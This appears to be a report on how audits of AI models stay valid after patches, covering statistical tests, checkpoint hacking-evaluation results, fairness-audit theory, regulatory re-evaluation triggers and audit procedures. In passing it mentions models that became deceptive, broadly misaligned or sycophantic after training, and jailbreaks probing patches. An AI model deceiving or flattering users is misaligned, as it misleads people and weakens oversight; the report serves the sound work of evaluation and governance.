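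The numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. The middle terms represent the random variation in the two measured rates, and the last is the margin squared. Halving the margin to 1 point therefore raises the number of prompts needed to about 5,870 per version. The calculation assumes that the patch left the failure rate at exactly 5%. If the rate had risen to 6%, which is still within the 2-point margin, the auditor would need about 6,400 prompts per version to have the same chance of clearing the patch.

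An equivalence test checks whether the change between versions is smaller than a set margin in both directions. It suits the claim that a near-final checkpoint was representative of the released model, since that claim would be wrong if either version scored higher by more than the margin. With the same 2-point margin and error rates, the test takes about 2,030 prompts per version.

Sending the same prompts to both versions can reduce these numbers considerably. Some prompts are much harder to refuse than others, and if each version receives different prompts, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. With paired prompts, the measured difference depends only on the cases where one version fails and the other doesn't. The non-inferiority test needs about 620 prompts if the versions disagree on 4% of them, split evenly, and about 310 if they disagree on 2%. The reduction is smaller if Quill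 often answers the same prompt differently from one attempt to the next, because those random disagreements count too. Pairing doesn't help if the developer has trained Quill on the prompts.

Testing several behaviours makes it harder for any patch to pass. Suppose a patch must pass tests for all eight kinds of bad behaviour that Domingues and colleagues measured. If the tests are independent, an unchanged model would have an 80% chance of passing each one but only about a 17% chance of passing all eight. Raising the chance of passing all eight to 80% would take about 3,000 unpaired prompts per version for each behaviour. Automated tests with short answers can use that many prompts, but manual red teaming and long hacking tasks usually can't.

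### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill, show that a few long tasks can establish little. The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's first evaluation, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts (quoted in Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

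The success rate doubled, but this could easily be chance. If both checkpoints were equally good, the probability of results at least this uneven would be about 0.37 under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. That is far above the usual limit of 0.05, and the newer checkpoint would have needed nine successes out of ten to get below it. AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

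These results are equally weak support for carrying the first score over to the newer checkpoint. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 points worse to 60 points better, so it includes both no change and a very large improvement.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives clearer evidence of a change. It is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and that no previous model had done so, including the earlier Mythos Preview. One success is enough to disprove a claim that Mythos Preview cannot complete the attack, but these results don't prove that the newer checkpoint is better. If the earlier one also had ten attempts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.21. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore’s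 Law* (2026) reports that AISI has observed later checkpoints of the same model can meaningfully shift estimates of its capability. That warning is reasonable, although these two simulations don't measure the size of the shift.

The choice of checkpoint also affects comparisons with other models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes that some sceptics played down Mythos Preview because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That equals the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's score and is half the newer checkpoint's.

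AISI could learn more from each attempt by comparing how many steps each checkpoint completed, since an attempt that reaches step 31 and one that stops at step 3 both count as failures in the success rate. The checkpoints would also need the same token budget.

### Fixing the audited answers

Some researchers have looked for mathematical guarantees that an audit result will still hold after the model changes. Like R²esPIR, their methods are for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals. They usually measure the gap between two groups' approval rates, known as demographic or statistical parity.

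Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays accurate when the company later switches to any permitted model. A permitted model gives the same answers as the old one on every case the auditor checked and belongs to a class of models the auditor knows in advance.

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score above a cutoff somewhere between 0 and 1,000. The auditor can find the cutoff with about ten questions, starting at 500 and halving the remaining range each time. If the lender later changes its model but still uses a single cutoff, the auditor can ask the same ten questions again. If the answers match, the cutoff is the same, so the approval rates can't have changed. Unlike the jailbreak prompts in an ordinary audit, these questions remain useful even if the lender has seen them.

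Random sampling doesn't give this protection. Suppose one group has 200 applicants, the lender rejects everyone in the other group, and its models can approve or reject any combination of applicants. The auditor checks 100 of the 200 at random and finds that the lender approves 50. An estimate of 50% would be reasonably accurate at the time. But the lender could then switch to a model that gives the same answers for those 100 applicants and different answers for the rest, which could move the group's approval rate to anywhere between 25% and 75%.

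Yan and Zhang's best method keeps track of every model that fits the answers so far. It chooses each question to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. It stops when the remaining models all have nearly the same gap between the groups, and reports the midpoint of the range of those gaps. Calculating the best question is impractical, even approximately, so they also offer a faster, randomised version. This version repeatedly picks a candidate model and chooses questions that will either rule it out or narrow the range enough to stop.

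The guarantee can require many more questions. In one of their examples, a fixed number of random questions is enough to estimate the gap for any population size, but a manipulation-proof audit needs a number proportional to the population. They also tested the faster method on data about reoffending and student performance, using between 20 and 120 questions. For every number of questions tested, it left the company less room to change the gap than random sampling or a standard learning method did. It had no consistent advantage over the learning method in ordinary accuracy.

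### Updates that preserve the audited property

Ajarra and Basu (2026) object in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* that this approach rules out most useful updates. If the audited answers are enough to reconstruct the model, a company that must preserve those answers can hardly change it. In the cutoff example, the lender could not move the cutoff at all.

One proposal is to preserve the property and let the individual answers change. The company tells the auditor what kind of model it wants to use next, for example a neural network in place of a simple formula. The auditor does not need to know what kind of model the company used before. The auditor takes a random sample of the old model's decisions, estimates the gap, and looks for models of the new kind with the same gap. The prospect class is the set of all models of the new kind whose gap is within a tolerance ε of the closest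 match available among them.

Ajarra and Basu define two levels of success:

- A class of new models is weakly auditable if, given enough samples, the auditor can find one model that matches the old gap as closely as the class allows, to within ε.
- It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find the whole prospect class. Every model on the auditor's list must preserve the gap, and the list must not omit any model that does.

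Both definitions allow a small probability of error, δ, which the auditor chooses in advance.

Suppose a lender's old model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 10 points. The lender is considering four new models, with gaps of 3, 9.5, 10 and 14 points. The prospect class contains the two models within the 1-point tolerance of the old model's gap, those with gaps of 9.5 and 10. A weak audit has to find one model in this class, while a strong audit has to find both and exclude the other two.

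The number of samples needed depends on how flexible the new models are. The usual measure of this is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models of one kind can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing points on a plane, it is three. Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, where SP stands for statistical parity, which treats some of those labelings as equivalent. With two men and one woman, there are eight ways to approve or reject them but only five different gaps:

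| Men approved | Woman approved | Ways this can happen | Men's approval rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 1 | 0 points |
| 1 | No | 2 | 50 points |
| 2 | No | 1 | 100 points |
| 0 | Yes | 1 | −100 points |
| 1 | Yes | 2 | −50 points |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 0 points |

Their formula also gives 5 for this case (2³ + 3 − 2² − 2¹). The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of 5, or about 2.3. In larger groups, the formula merges only some of the labelings that share a gap, so the SP dimension is not much smaller than the VC dimension.

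Ajarra and Basu prove that a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and that the number of samples required is roughly proportional to the SP dimension divided by ε². They acknowledge that learning a model of that kind takes the same number of samples, up to a constant factor. The method therefore gives the company more freedom to update, but it doesn't greatly reduce the number of samples the audit needs.

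They also report a negative result for classes so flexible that their VC dimension is infinite: no finite sample is enough for either kind of audit. The proof contains a slip, since it implies that the count in the three-person example must be at least 6, but a slightly weaker bound follows from the same formula and leads to the same conclusion. A second negative result is that the prospect class itself can be infinite. Even with straight lines on a plane, infinitely many lines between two boundaries may all produce the same gap, so an auditor who checked them one by one would never finish.

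To get around this, Ajarra and Basu draw a limited number of new models at random and estimate what share of them preserve the gap. They tested this on the same two kinds of data that Yan and Zhang used, replacing a simple statistical model with either a small neural network or a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Only 7.5% of the new models preserved the gap in one experiment, and 12.5% did in another. With 1,000 samples, the estimated share was within half a percentage point of the true share.

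The results for the gap itself are less convincing. Ajarra and Basu write that the error stayed below their tolerance of 0.5 points, but the errors in their table are 2.3 points for the reoffending data and 0.8 for the student data. An auditor relying on these estimates could approve an update that changed the gap by more than the tolerance.

Preserving the gap is also a limited guarantee. The definition uses only the gap's size, so a lender could switch from approving 60% of men and 50% of women to approving 50% of men and 60% of women. The audited property would be unchanged, even though the lender would now favour women instead of men. The lender could also approve only 20% of men and 10% of women, which would preserve the gap but turn away most of the people it used to accept.

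### Why the theory does not yet cover language models

These methods are as hard to apply to chatbots as Godinot and colleagues' R²esPIR protocol, for the same reasons. Attackers also look for the prompts most likely to cause a failure, so an average over typical requests can stay the same while the worst cases become much worse. More recent work on how far companies can manipulate these audits, such as *Fairness Auditing* (2026), still uses the simpler yes-or-no setting.

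The guarantees also cover few properties. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) explains that its results extend easily to other differences between groups, but that manipulation-proof auditing of properties such as privacy remains an open problem. Ajarra and Basu show how their framework could handle prediction errors and resistance to altered inputs, though for altered inputs they leave open which kinds of model an auditor could check. None of this work offers a way to establish that an updated model still can't help build a weapon or still doesn't deceive its users.

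A real language model has a finite number of weights, so the result about infinite flexibility doesn't strictly apply, but an audit could still need an impractical number of samples. If a class of models had an SP dimension of one million, estimating a gap to within five percentage points would take about 400 million samples, ignoring constant factors. Large language models have many billions of weights, and flexibility generally grows with size. Sampling candidate models would also be impractical. If 7.5% of candidates preserved the property, a developer would have to train about 13 on average to find one.

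Ajarra and Basu suggest that their method could suit language models because developers update them so often, but leave this to future work. A patch made by a short training run starts from known weights and can reach only some of the possible models of the same size, so an audit based on a theory of only those models might need far fewer samples. Researchers would first have to work out which behaviours a short run can produce. This will probably be difficult, given the experiments in which training on bad car-maintenance advice made GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

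## What do laws, standards and company policies require after a change?

Laws, standards and company policies determine who must check whether an old result still describes a patched model, and when. They do this through re-evaluation triggers, which are changes or events that require new testing or at least a new report. For general-purpose models, the developer usually decides whether a trigger has occurred. Two older sets of rules, for medical software and for security products, give outsiders more control over that decision.

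### Updating a Model Report in the EU

The most detailed triggers are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers can sign this voluntary code to show how they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined in 2025.

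When a signatory releases such a model, it gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. It has to update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- A condition that the developer listed in the report as one that would undermine its reasoning has come true.
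- The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, for example through further post-training or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model, or companies are building it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the original tests or make much better ones possible.

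In the first example, the developer writes its own conditions. It could commit to a number, such as a score on a hacking test, or choose conditions so vague that they would rarely apply.

The deadline depends on what prompted the update. For a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before it releases the change. For other causes, it only has to act within a reasonable time. This seems to allow urgent repairs. If users discover a dangerous jailbreak and the developer blocks it with a filter, the jailbreak is the reason for the update, so the filter can go live before the assessment and report are finished. Retraining the model to refuse is harder to classify, because the training could change its other behaviour.

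In a full assessment, the developer identifies and analyses the risks again but doesn't have to repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". The code sets no standard of evidence for reusing those parts, so a developer could rely on a fairly weak argument that they still apply. The report must also describe the limits of each safety measure. One example in the code is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. Patching a model against an audit's own findings has the same problem.

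A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on another full assessment. The developer can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its tools) have not changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one for every identified risk. If the first exception is read literally, even a small change in behaviour would rule it out.

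Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of time or training. They also review their whole safety framework at least every 12 months.

### The exemption for similar models

To show that a model is similarly safe or safer, the developer compares it with a "safe reference model". The reference must either have completed the full assessment with acceptable results or have reached the market before the code came out. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The newer model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

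1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

A patched model could qualify by comparison with its own earlier version, because the code treats each version as a separate model in comparisons. The developer would then not need an external evaluation for that risk or have to give outside researchers free access to study it after release.

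The benchmark condition makes sense for capabilities, because a model that scores no better than its predecessor on biology is unlikely to be much more useful to someone building a weapon. But it is a poor check on tendencies, since a model can become far more deceptive while its general capability barely changes, as Gemma-4-31B did. The third condition would exclude such a model only if the developer knew about the deception, and a developer that tested only capabilities might not know.

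The code calls for a wide safety margin for measurement error, but it doesn't specify the number of test items or the permitted difference, both of which a proper equivalence test requires. A developer could therefore pass with a noisy comparison on a small benchmark.

The code also seems to prevent a developer from comparing each patch only with the one before, which could let small increases in risk add up. A model that skipped part of the full assessment doesn't qualify as a reference, so each new version would have to match the last one that went through the whole process. However, models released before the code came out can serve as references without any assessment under it.

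A reference can also lose its status, for instance if someone finds a dangerous ability that the original tests missed. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

### External evaluators under the code

Unless a model is exempt, qualified outsiders must take part in each full assessment, including one that a patch triggers. The only other exception is for a developer that searches early, such as through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find suitable evaluators. That developer must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

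Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, evaluators should receive computing power, engineering support and enough time, as well as past test results, relevant training data and the system prompt. Where appropriate, they should also be able to read the model's reasoning and test a version with the fewest safeguards. Under Appendix 3.5, the developer can't store or analyse evaluators' prompts and results without express permission, which gives held-out tests some protection.

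Neither appendix requires outsiders to test the exact version that reaches the public. The code uses "model" for whichever versions the context requires, and the Model Report must describe the versions on the market. Testing a near-final checkpoint therefore appears acceptable if the developer can justify applying the results to the release. Still, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's approach to risk management far more demanding than current industry practice.

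### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Once these rules take effect, the provider will have to carry out a conformity assessment before sale to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, if a system goes on learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical documentation aren't substantial modifications.

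Suppose the maker of a hiring tool plans to retrain it every month on new applications and documents how it will keep error rates within set limits. Retraining that follows the plan would not require a new assessment, but using the tool to choose which employees to dismiss would, because that changes its purpose.

The rule adds little outside scrutiny, because most providers of high-risk systems can carry out the assessment themselves. It also doesn't apply to a general-purpose model on its own. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model that its developer trains further still counts as the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals would use a tiny fraction of that, so it wouldn't trigger those duties.

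### Modified versions in California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have adopted almost identical triggers for developers' duties. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, use the same phrase. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

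| Law | Status in late 2026 | Trigger after a change | Yearly duty for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Report on a "substantially modified version" | Review the safety framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | Review the safety framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed, takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The same | Review the framework and hire an independent auditor |

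The National Law Review lists California's transparency report requirement among the duties already in effect. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted an AI safety law on 6 July, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

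None of the laws defines "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough to require a new report. Companies might comply either by setting a numerical limit or by promising to use their judgement.

The laws also don't require a new test. A large developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under its own framework and say how far third parties were involved. The laws don't appear to stop it from relying on an earlier checkpoint's results if its framework allows that. However, all three prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that presented an old checkpoint's scores as those of the released model might now break this rule. Before any of the laws existed,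 Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of presenting scores this way for o1.

Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under any of the three laws. A developer in a rolling audit could therefore send an auditor ten versions without publishing a report for each.

The yearly duties concern the company's procedures more than its models. Even the annual audit in Illinois, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's most significant difference from the other two, is a compliance audit. Under SB 315, the auditor must say whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor could check whether the developer followed its own definition of a substantial modification, but could also find it fully compliant without prompting its models.

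### An audit that lasts a year

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a rule that sets audit timing purely by the calendar. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares the tool's selection rates or scores for candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer publishes a summary.

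The law doesn't specifically require a new audit when the model changes. If the auditor finishes in January and the vendor retrains the tool in February, the employer can apparently keep citing the January audit until the following January. A large enough change might make it a different tool that needs its own audit, but the law has no test for this. Facchini's results suggest that such an audit may not stay accurate for a year.

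### From numbers to judgement in company policies

State law could make a company's precise promise to retest a model enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that fails to comply with its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties also give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, though the framework a company publishes under state law may be separate from its main safety policy.

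Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all began with numerical triggers and later moved towards relying on judgement. Several of the early triggers used effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods.

| Policy | Earlier triggers | Later triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements | From February 2026: risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis for a significantly more capable release |
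| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Every doubling of effective compute, in the draft of December 2023 | From April 2025: new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and changes in deployment that make earlier reports inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, as an aim in May 2024 | From September 2025: first release, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

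Effective compute was a reasonable guide when companies improved models mainly by making the first stage of training larger, but it is a poor guide to patches. The fine-tuning that made GPT-4o broadly misaligned fell far below all of these numerical limits. OpenAI's later version also covers new deployment conditions, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, which can create risk even if the company does no further training.

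But the newer triggers are harder to check. A company knows whether it has doubled the compute, and an inspector with access to its records could confirm it, whereas experts might reasonably disagree about whether a rise in performance is material.

None of the later versions requires an outside evaluator to repeat its tests on the final model. Testing under OpenAI's framework is meant to estimate what an attacker could get out of the deployment candidate, so it may use a version that rarely refuses instead of the product itself.

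### Pre-approved changes to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with changing models earlier, because manufacturers wanted to keep retraining medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. It can then make the planned changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan exactly.

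The FDA's final guidance on AI software, published in December 2024, divides the plan into three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer expects to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results the new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original, and considers the benefits and risks of each change both alone and in combination with the others.

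Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, and plans to retrain it for a new brand of scanner. Its approved plan says the new version must detect at least 92% of bleeds in a separate set of scans and raise no more false alarms than before. The company can release a version that detects 94% and passes the false-alarm test, but the plan doesn't allow it to release one that detects 91%, even if the current version does worse on the new scanner. The company has to set the pass mark before it sees the result, so that it can't justify a poor result afterwards.

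The FDA expects a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The device generally has to keep its intended use, so the manufacturer couldn't use this plan to add tumour detection. Changing the plan itself usually requires another review.

### Minor and major changes to certified products

Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body issues the certificate. The certificate applies to a particular version in a particular configuration, so the process resembles a frozen audit. It has the same weakness, since a security product would soon become unsafe without further patches.

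The scheme's answer is called assurance continuity. It works as follows:

1. The developer changes the certified product and runs its own regression tests.
2. It writes an impact analysis report, which lists every change, the parts of the product affected and the likely effect on security.
3. The certification body reviews the report and decides whether the changes are minor or major.
4. For minor changes, it publishes an addendum that extends the certificate to the new version. For major ones, a laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, although it can reuse earlier results that still apply.

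A change is minor if it affects the evidence so little that no independent evaluator needs to repeat any work. The number of lines of code altered doesn't determine this. Rewriting a whole help menu could be minor, while altering one line in the code that checks passwords could be major. Several minor changes can also add up to a major one.

An addendum covers less than the original certificate. The laboratory doesn't look for new ways to attack the product, so the judgement about its resistance to attack still dates from the first evaluation. A separate procedure, called reassessment, tests an unchanged product against newer attacks. Certificates also normally expire after five years, even if the product hasn't changed.

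### What transfers to general-purpose models

The FDA's system is useful mainly because the regulator and the manufacturer agree on the test and the pass mark before the change exists. A similar plan could cover many routine patches to a general-purpose model, such as stricter filters or new training data for refusals. The EU's code comes close, since a Model Report must describe how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months. But the code sets no pass marks for the intended changes, and describing a change in advance doesn't exempt it from assessment.

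A predetermined plan is much less convincing when the change affects behaviour that nobody thought to test. The manufacturer of software that reads brain scans can measure most of what matters because the software has a single task, but a general-purpose model has no comparable limit on its uses. A plan for training GPT-4o on car-maintenance advice would probably have included tests about cars and missed the wider misalignment. People who write jailbreaks also look for whatever the latest patch missed, while brain scans don't change in response to the software that reads them.

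Another attraction of assurance continuity for AI audits is that the certification body decides which changes are minor. It relies on the developer's report but can reject the developer's classification. The state laws and company policies leave the decision to the developer, which has the best information but also the strongest reason to avoid a delay.

The impact analysis is harder to apply to AI models. In ordinary software, a developer can often trace which parts depend on the code it changed, and show that a new menu can't affect password checks. Nobody can yet reliably trace the effects of a change to a model's weights, so almost any retraining would count as a major change under the standard for certified products. The method suits the outer layers of an AI system better, because a developer can list which products use each filter or prompt. The developer would still need to run tests,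 since these layers can interact, as Beaker's search engine and filter did.

### Dates and events

Event triggers direct audit effort to where the risk has changed. If a developer gives its model access to a laboratory's equipment, waiting for the next annual audit would be reckless. But an event trigger works only if someone notices the event and judges it material. OpenAI saw no reason to hold back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the tests it relied on looked good. A developer can also avoid the trigger by splitting one large change into ten small ones, each below the threshold, unless the rule requires comparing the model with the last fully tested version.

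An audit date is much harder to dispute. Regular testing can reveal changes that the developer overlooked, including silent updates by a hosting company, and it lets evaluators try new attacks on an unchanged model. The drawback is that a fault may go untested for months. If faults are equally likely to appear at any time of year, the average wait for the next audit is six months with yearly audits and three months with six-monthly ones. A developer that releases a new version every six weeks would release eight or nine a year, and a yearly audit might test one of them.

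Frequent scheduled evaluations shorten the wait after a change but take up scarce evaluators' time on models that may not have changed. For deliberate changes, an event trigger is better because the developer knows about the change in advance and can test it before release. A calendar trigger is a useful backup for changes that nobody planned or noticed. Of the rules for general-purpose models, the EU's code combines the two triggers most fully, although its six-month deadline covers only each developer's most capable models.

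### One patch under each regime

Suppose Tern, the coding model, keeps failing long tasks because it formats its requests to tools incorrectly. Its developer fine-tunes it for a day on 2,000 corrected examples. Tern now completes 9% of a set of hacking tasks, up from 4% but still below the 50% that the developer treats as dangerous. Tests of its other behaviour show no change. The last four rows of the table describe hypothetical retraining of the same kind in other products.

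| Regime | Likely classification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Probably not material, unless the Model Report set a lower limit | No new assessment before release, but one at the six-month deadline if Tern is among the developer's most capable models |
| California, New York and Illinois | Depends on the developer's own definition of "substantially modified" | Either a new transparency report or nothing |
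| Anthropic's policy | No separate trigger for a change this small | Covered in the next regular risk report |
| OpenAI's framework | An incremental update, unless the gain is unexpectedly significant | Probably no new report |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Depends on whether the gain is material | A new risk assessment if it is |
| AI Act, for a high-risk system | Not substantial if planned, or if compliance and purpose are unaffected | No new conformity assessment |
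| Local Law 144, for a hiring tool | Not a trigger | The old audit stays valid until the year is up |
| FDA, for a medical device | Permitted if the plan includes this retraining and the new version passes | Release without a new submission |
| Common Criteria, for a security product | Probably major, because the developer can't show which functions the new weights affect | A laboratory re-evaluates the product |

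Most of these answers are defensible because the score, although it doubled, is still only 9%, far below 50%. If the patch had raised it to 45%, the EU's code would almost certainly require a full assessment before release, and any of the three companies would find it hard to call the change immaterial under its own policy. The result under Local Law 144 would be the same as before.

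## How should an audit be run when the model is going to change?

An auditor who expects patches should agree with the developer in advance on how to label versions, when the audited copy stays fixed, and what happens if it changes anyway. Published guidance for evaluators covers record-keeping much better than it covers patches, so a workable procedure also has to draw on past audits and experiments.

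### Guidance on versions

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) gives the most detailed advice on records. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. The paper advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact test code and every setting, and to keep complete logs. Each log should have a tag showing whether it came from debugging, development or a final test. The tests need version numbers too, so that a later reader can tell a bug fix from a redesign.

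The network wrote this advice mainly for automated tests of what a model can do. The advice does not cover attacks on safeguards or tests of a model's tendencies, even though a patch is most likely to change those results. The network warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, and recommends comparing a small first run with the developer's own scores. But it gives no procedure for cases where the developer changes the model partway through an evaluation.

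The network built on a US draft, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US centre CAISI released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers only automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. A Princeton University comment quotes the draft's introduction, which focuses on capabilities but notes that many of the draft's practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness.

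The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard for evaluators' working conditions called AEF-1. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main conditions as sufficient access, computing power and time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. An evaluator without enough time or computing power could not test a second version of a model, though none of the conditions is specifically about versions.

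The Frontier Model Forum says that repeating a developer's tests may require a "near-identical" model, while a "representative" one may be enough for an assessor using its own methods. It defines neither term, so a developer can call a checkpoint representative without listing what changed afterwards.

| Guidance | Advice on versions | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, as the network relays it | Keep tests comparable across versions and dates | Limited to automated benchmarks |
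| International network | Record the version, provider and settings, and tag every run | No procedure for a patch during testing |
| AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it | Enough access, time and computing power to repeat tests | No condition specifically about versions |
| Frontier Model Forum | Use a near-identical or representative version | No definition of either term, and no procedure for patches |

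For a change log, an auditor could ask a developer for the same records that the Australian Government expects from agencies that build AI systems. Its *Apply version control practices* requires these agencies to record dates, changes since the last version and approvals from accountable officials. They should also label which versions are in live use and store enough information to restore an earlier one.

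### Before testing begins

| Term | What the auditor and developer agree | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | One label for each combination of weights and configuration, with a hash of each layer | Guidance for the label, inference for the hashes |
| Configuration record | Reasoning setting, tools, harness, system prompt and safeguards | Guidance from OpenAI and the network |
| Freeze periods | Dates when nobody changes the audited copy, including the last days before release | Inference |
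| Emergency patches | What counts as an emergency, and who on each side can approve a change | Inference, adapted from the Australian rule on approvals |
| Old snapshots | How long each tested version stays available | Charnock and colleagues recommend continued access, but the period is an inference |
| Repeat rule | Which changes require a partial or full repeat | Inference |
| Publication | What the auditor can say about versions that never reach the public | AEF-1 for control over conclusions, inference for unreleased versions |

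If the developer expects to make repairs, two short freezes are more useful than one long one. The auditor looks for faults during the first freeze and measures the repaired model during the second. The second matters more for users, so the auditor should reserve time for it before planning anything else.

An emergency should be defined narrowly, for example as a fault that is already harming someone. Otherwise any embarrassing finding just before launch could justify breaking the freeze. The approval rule applies only to the auditor's copy, so it never delays a repair to the public service.

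Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need access to the same model even after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. Keeping that access for at least three months after launch would be sensible, in case the auditor later finds a fault in its own software. Adan and colleagues treat the ability to repeat tests as a condition of independence. Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing for a 2025 joint exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran the models itself. An evaluator that doesn't run the models would need someone else to rerun its tests after every patch.

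The network also describes preregistration, in which evaluators approve their experiments and a draft report before they receive the model. An auditor who expects the model to change should preregister the repeat rule too, for the same reason the FDA wants pass marks set in advance.

### Publishing findings about an old version

Evaluators' right to publish can depend on which version of a model they tested. In late 2025, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators could publish without its approval after a model's release if they had independently tested the deployed model. Findings from before release still needed its approval, as in the contract excerpts it published that year. OpenAI also had the final say on what appeared in its system cards, although it let evaluators check its summaries for factual errors.

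Under those terms, an auditor who finds a fault before release could try to reproduce it on the public model and publish that result freely. That wouldn't work if OpenAI had already repaired the fault, or if the test required a model without safeguards. Apollo's 2026 terms are better, so the 2025 answers may not describe OpenAI's current agreements.

Other companies gave the institute different answers. Anthropic and xAI allowed publication after a review that could lead to redactions, while Z.ai, a Chinese developer, required no approval after release. xAI also said it had released the same version that went through its final round of safety tests, but it did not name its outside evaluators, so nobody else can ask them to confirm this.

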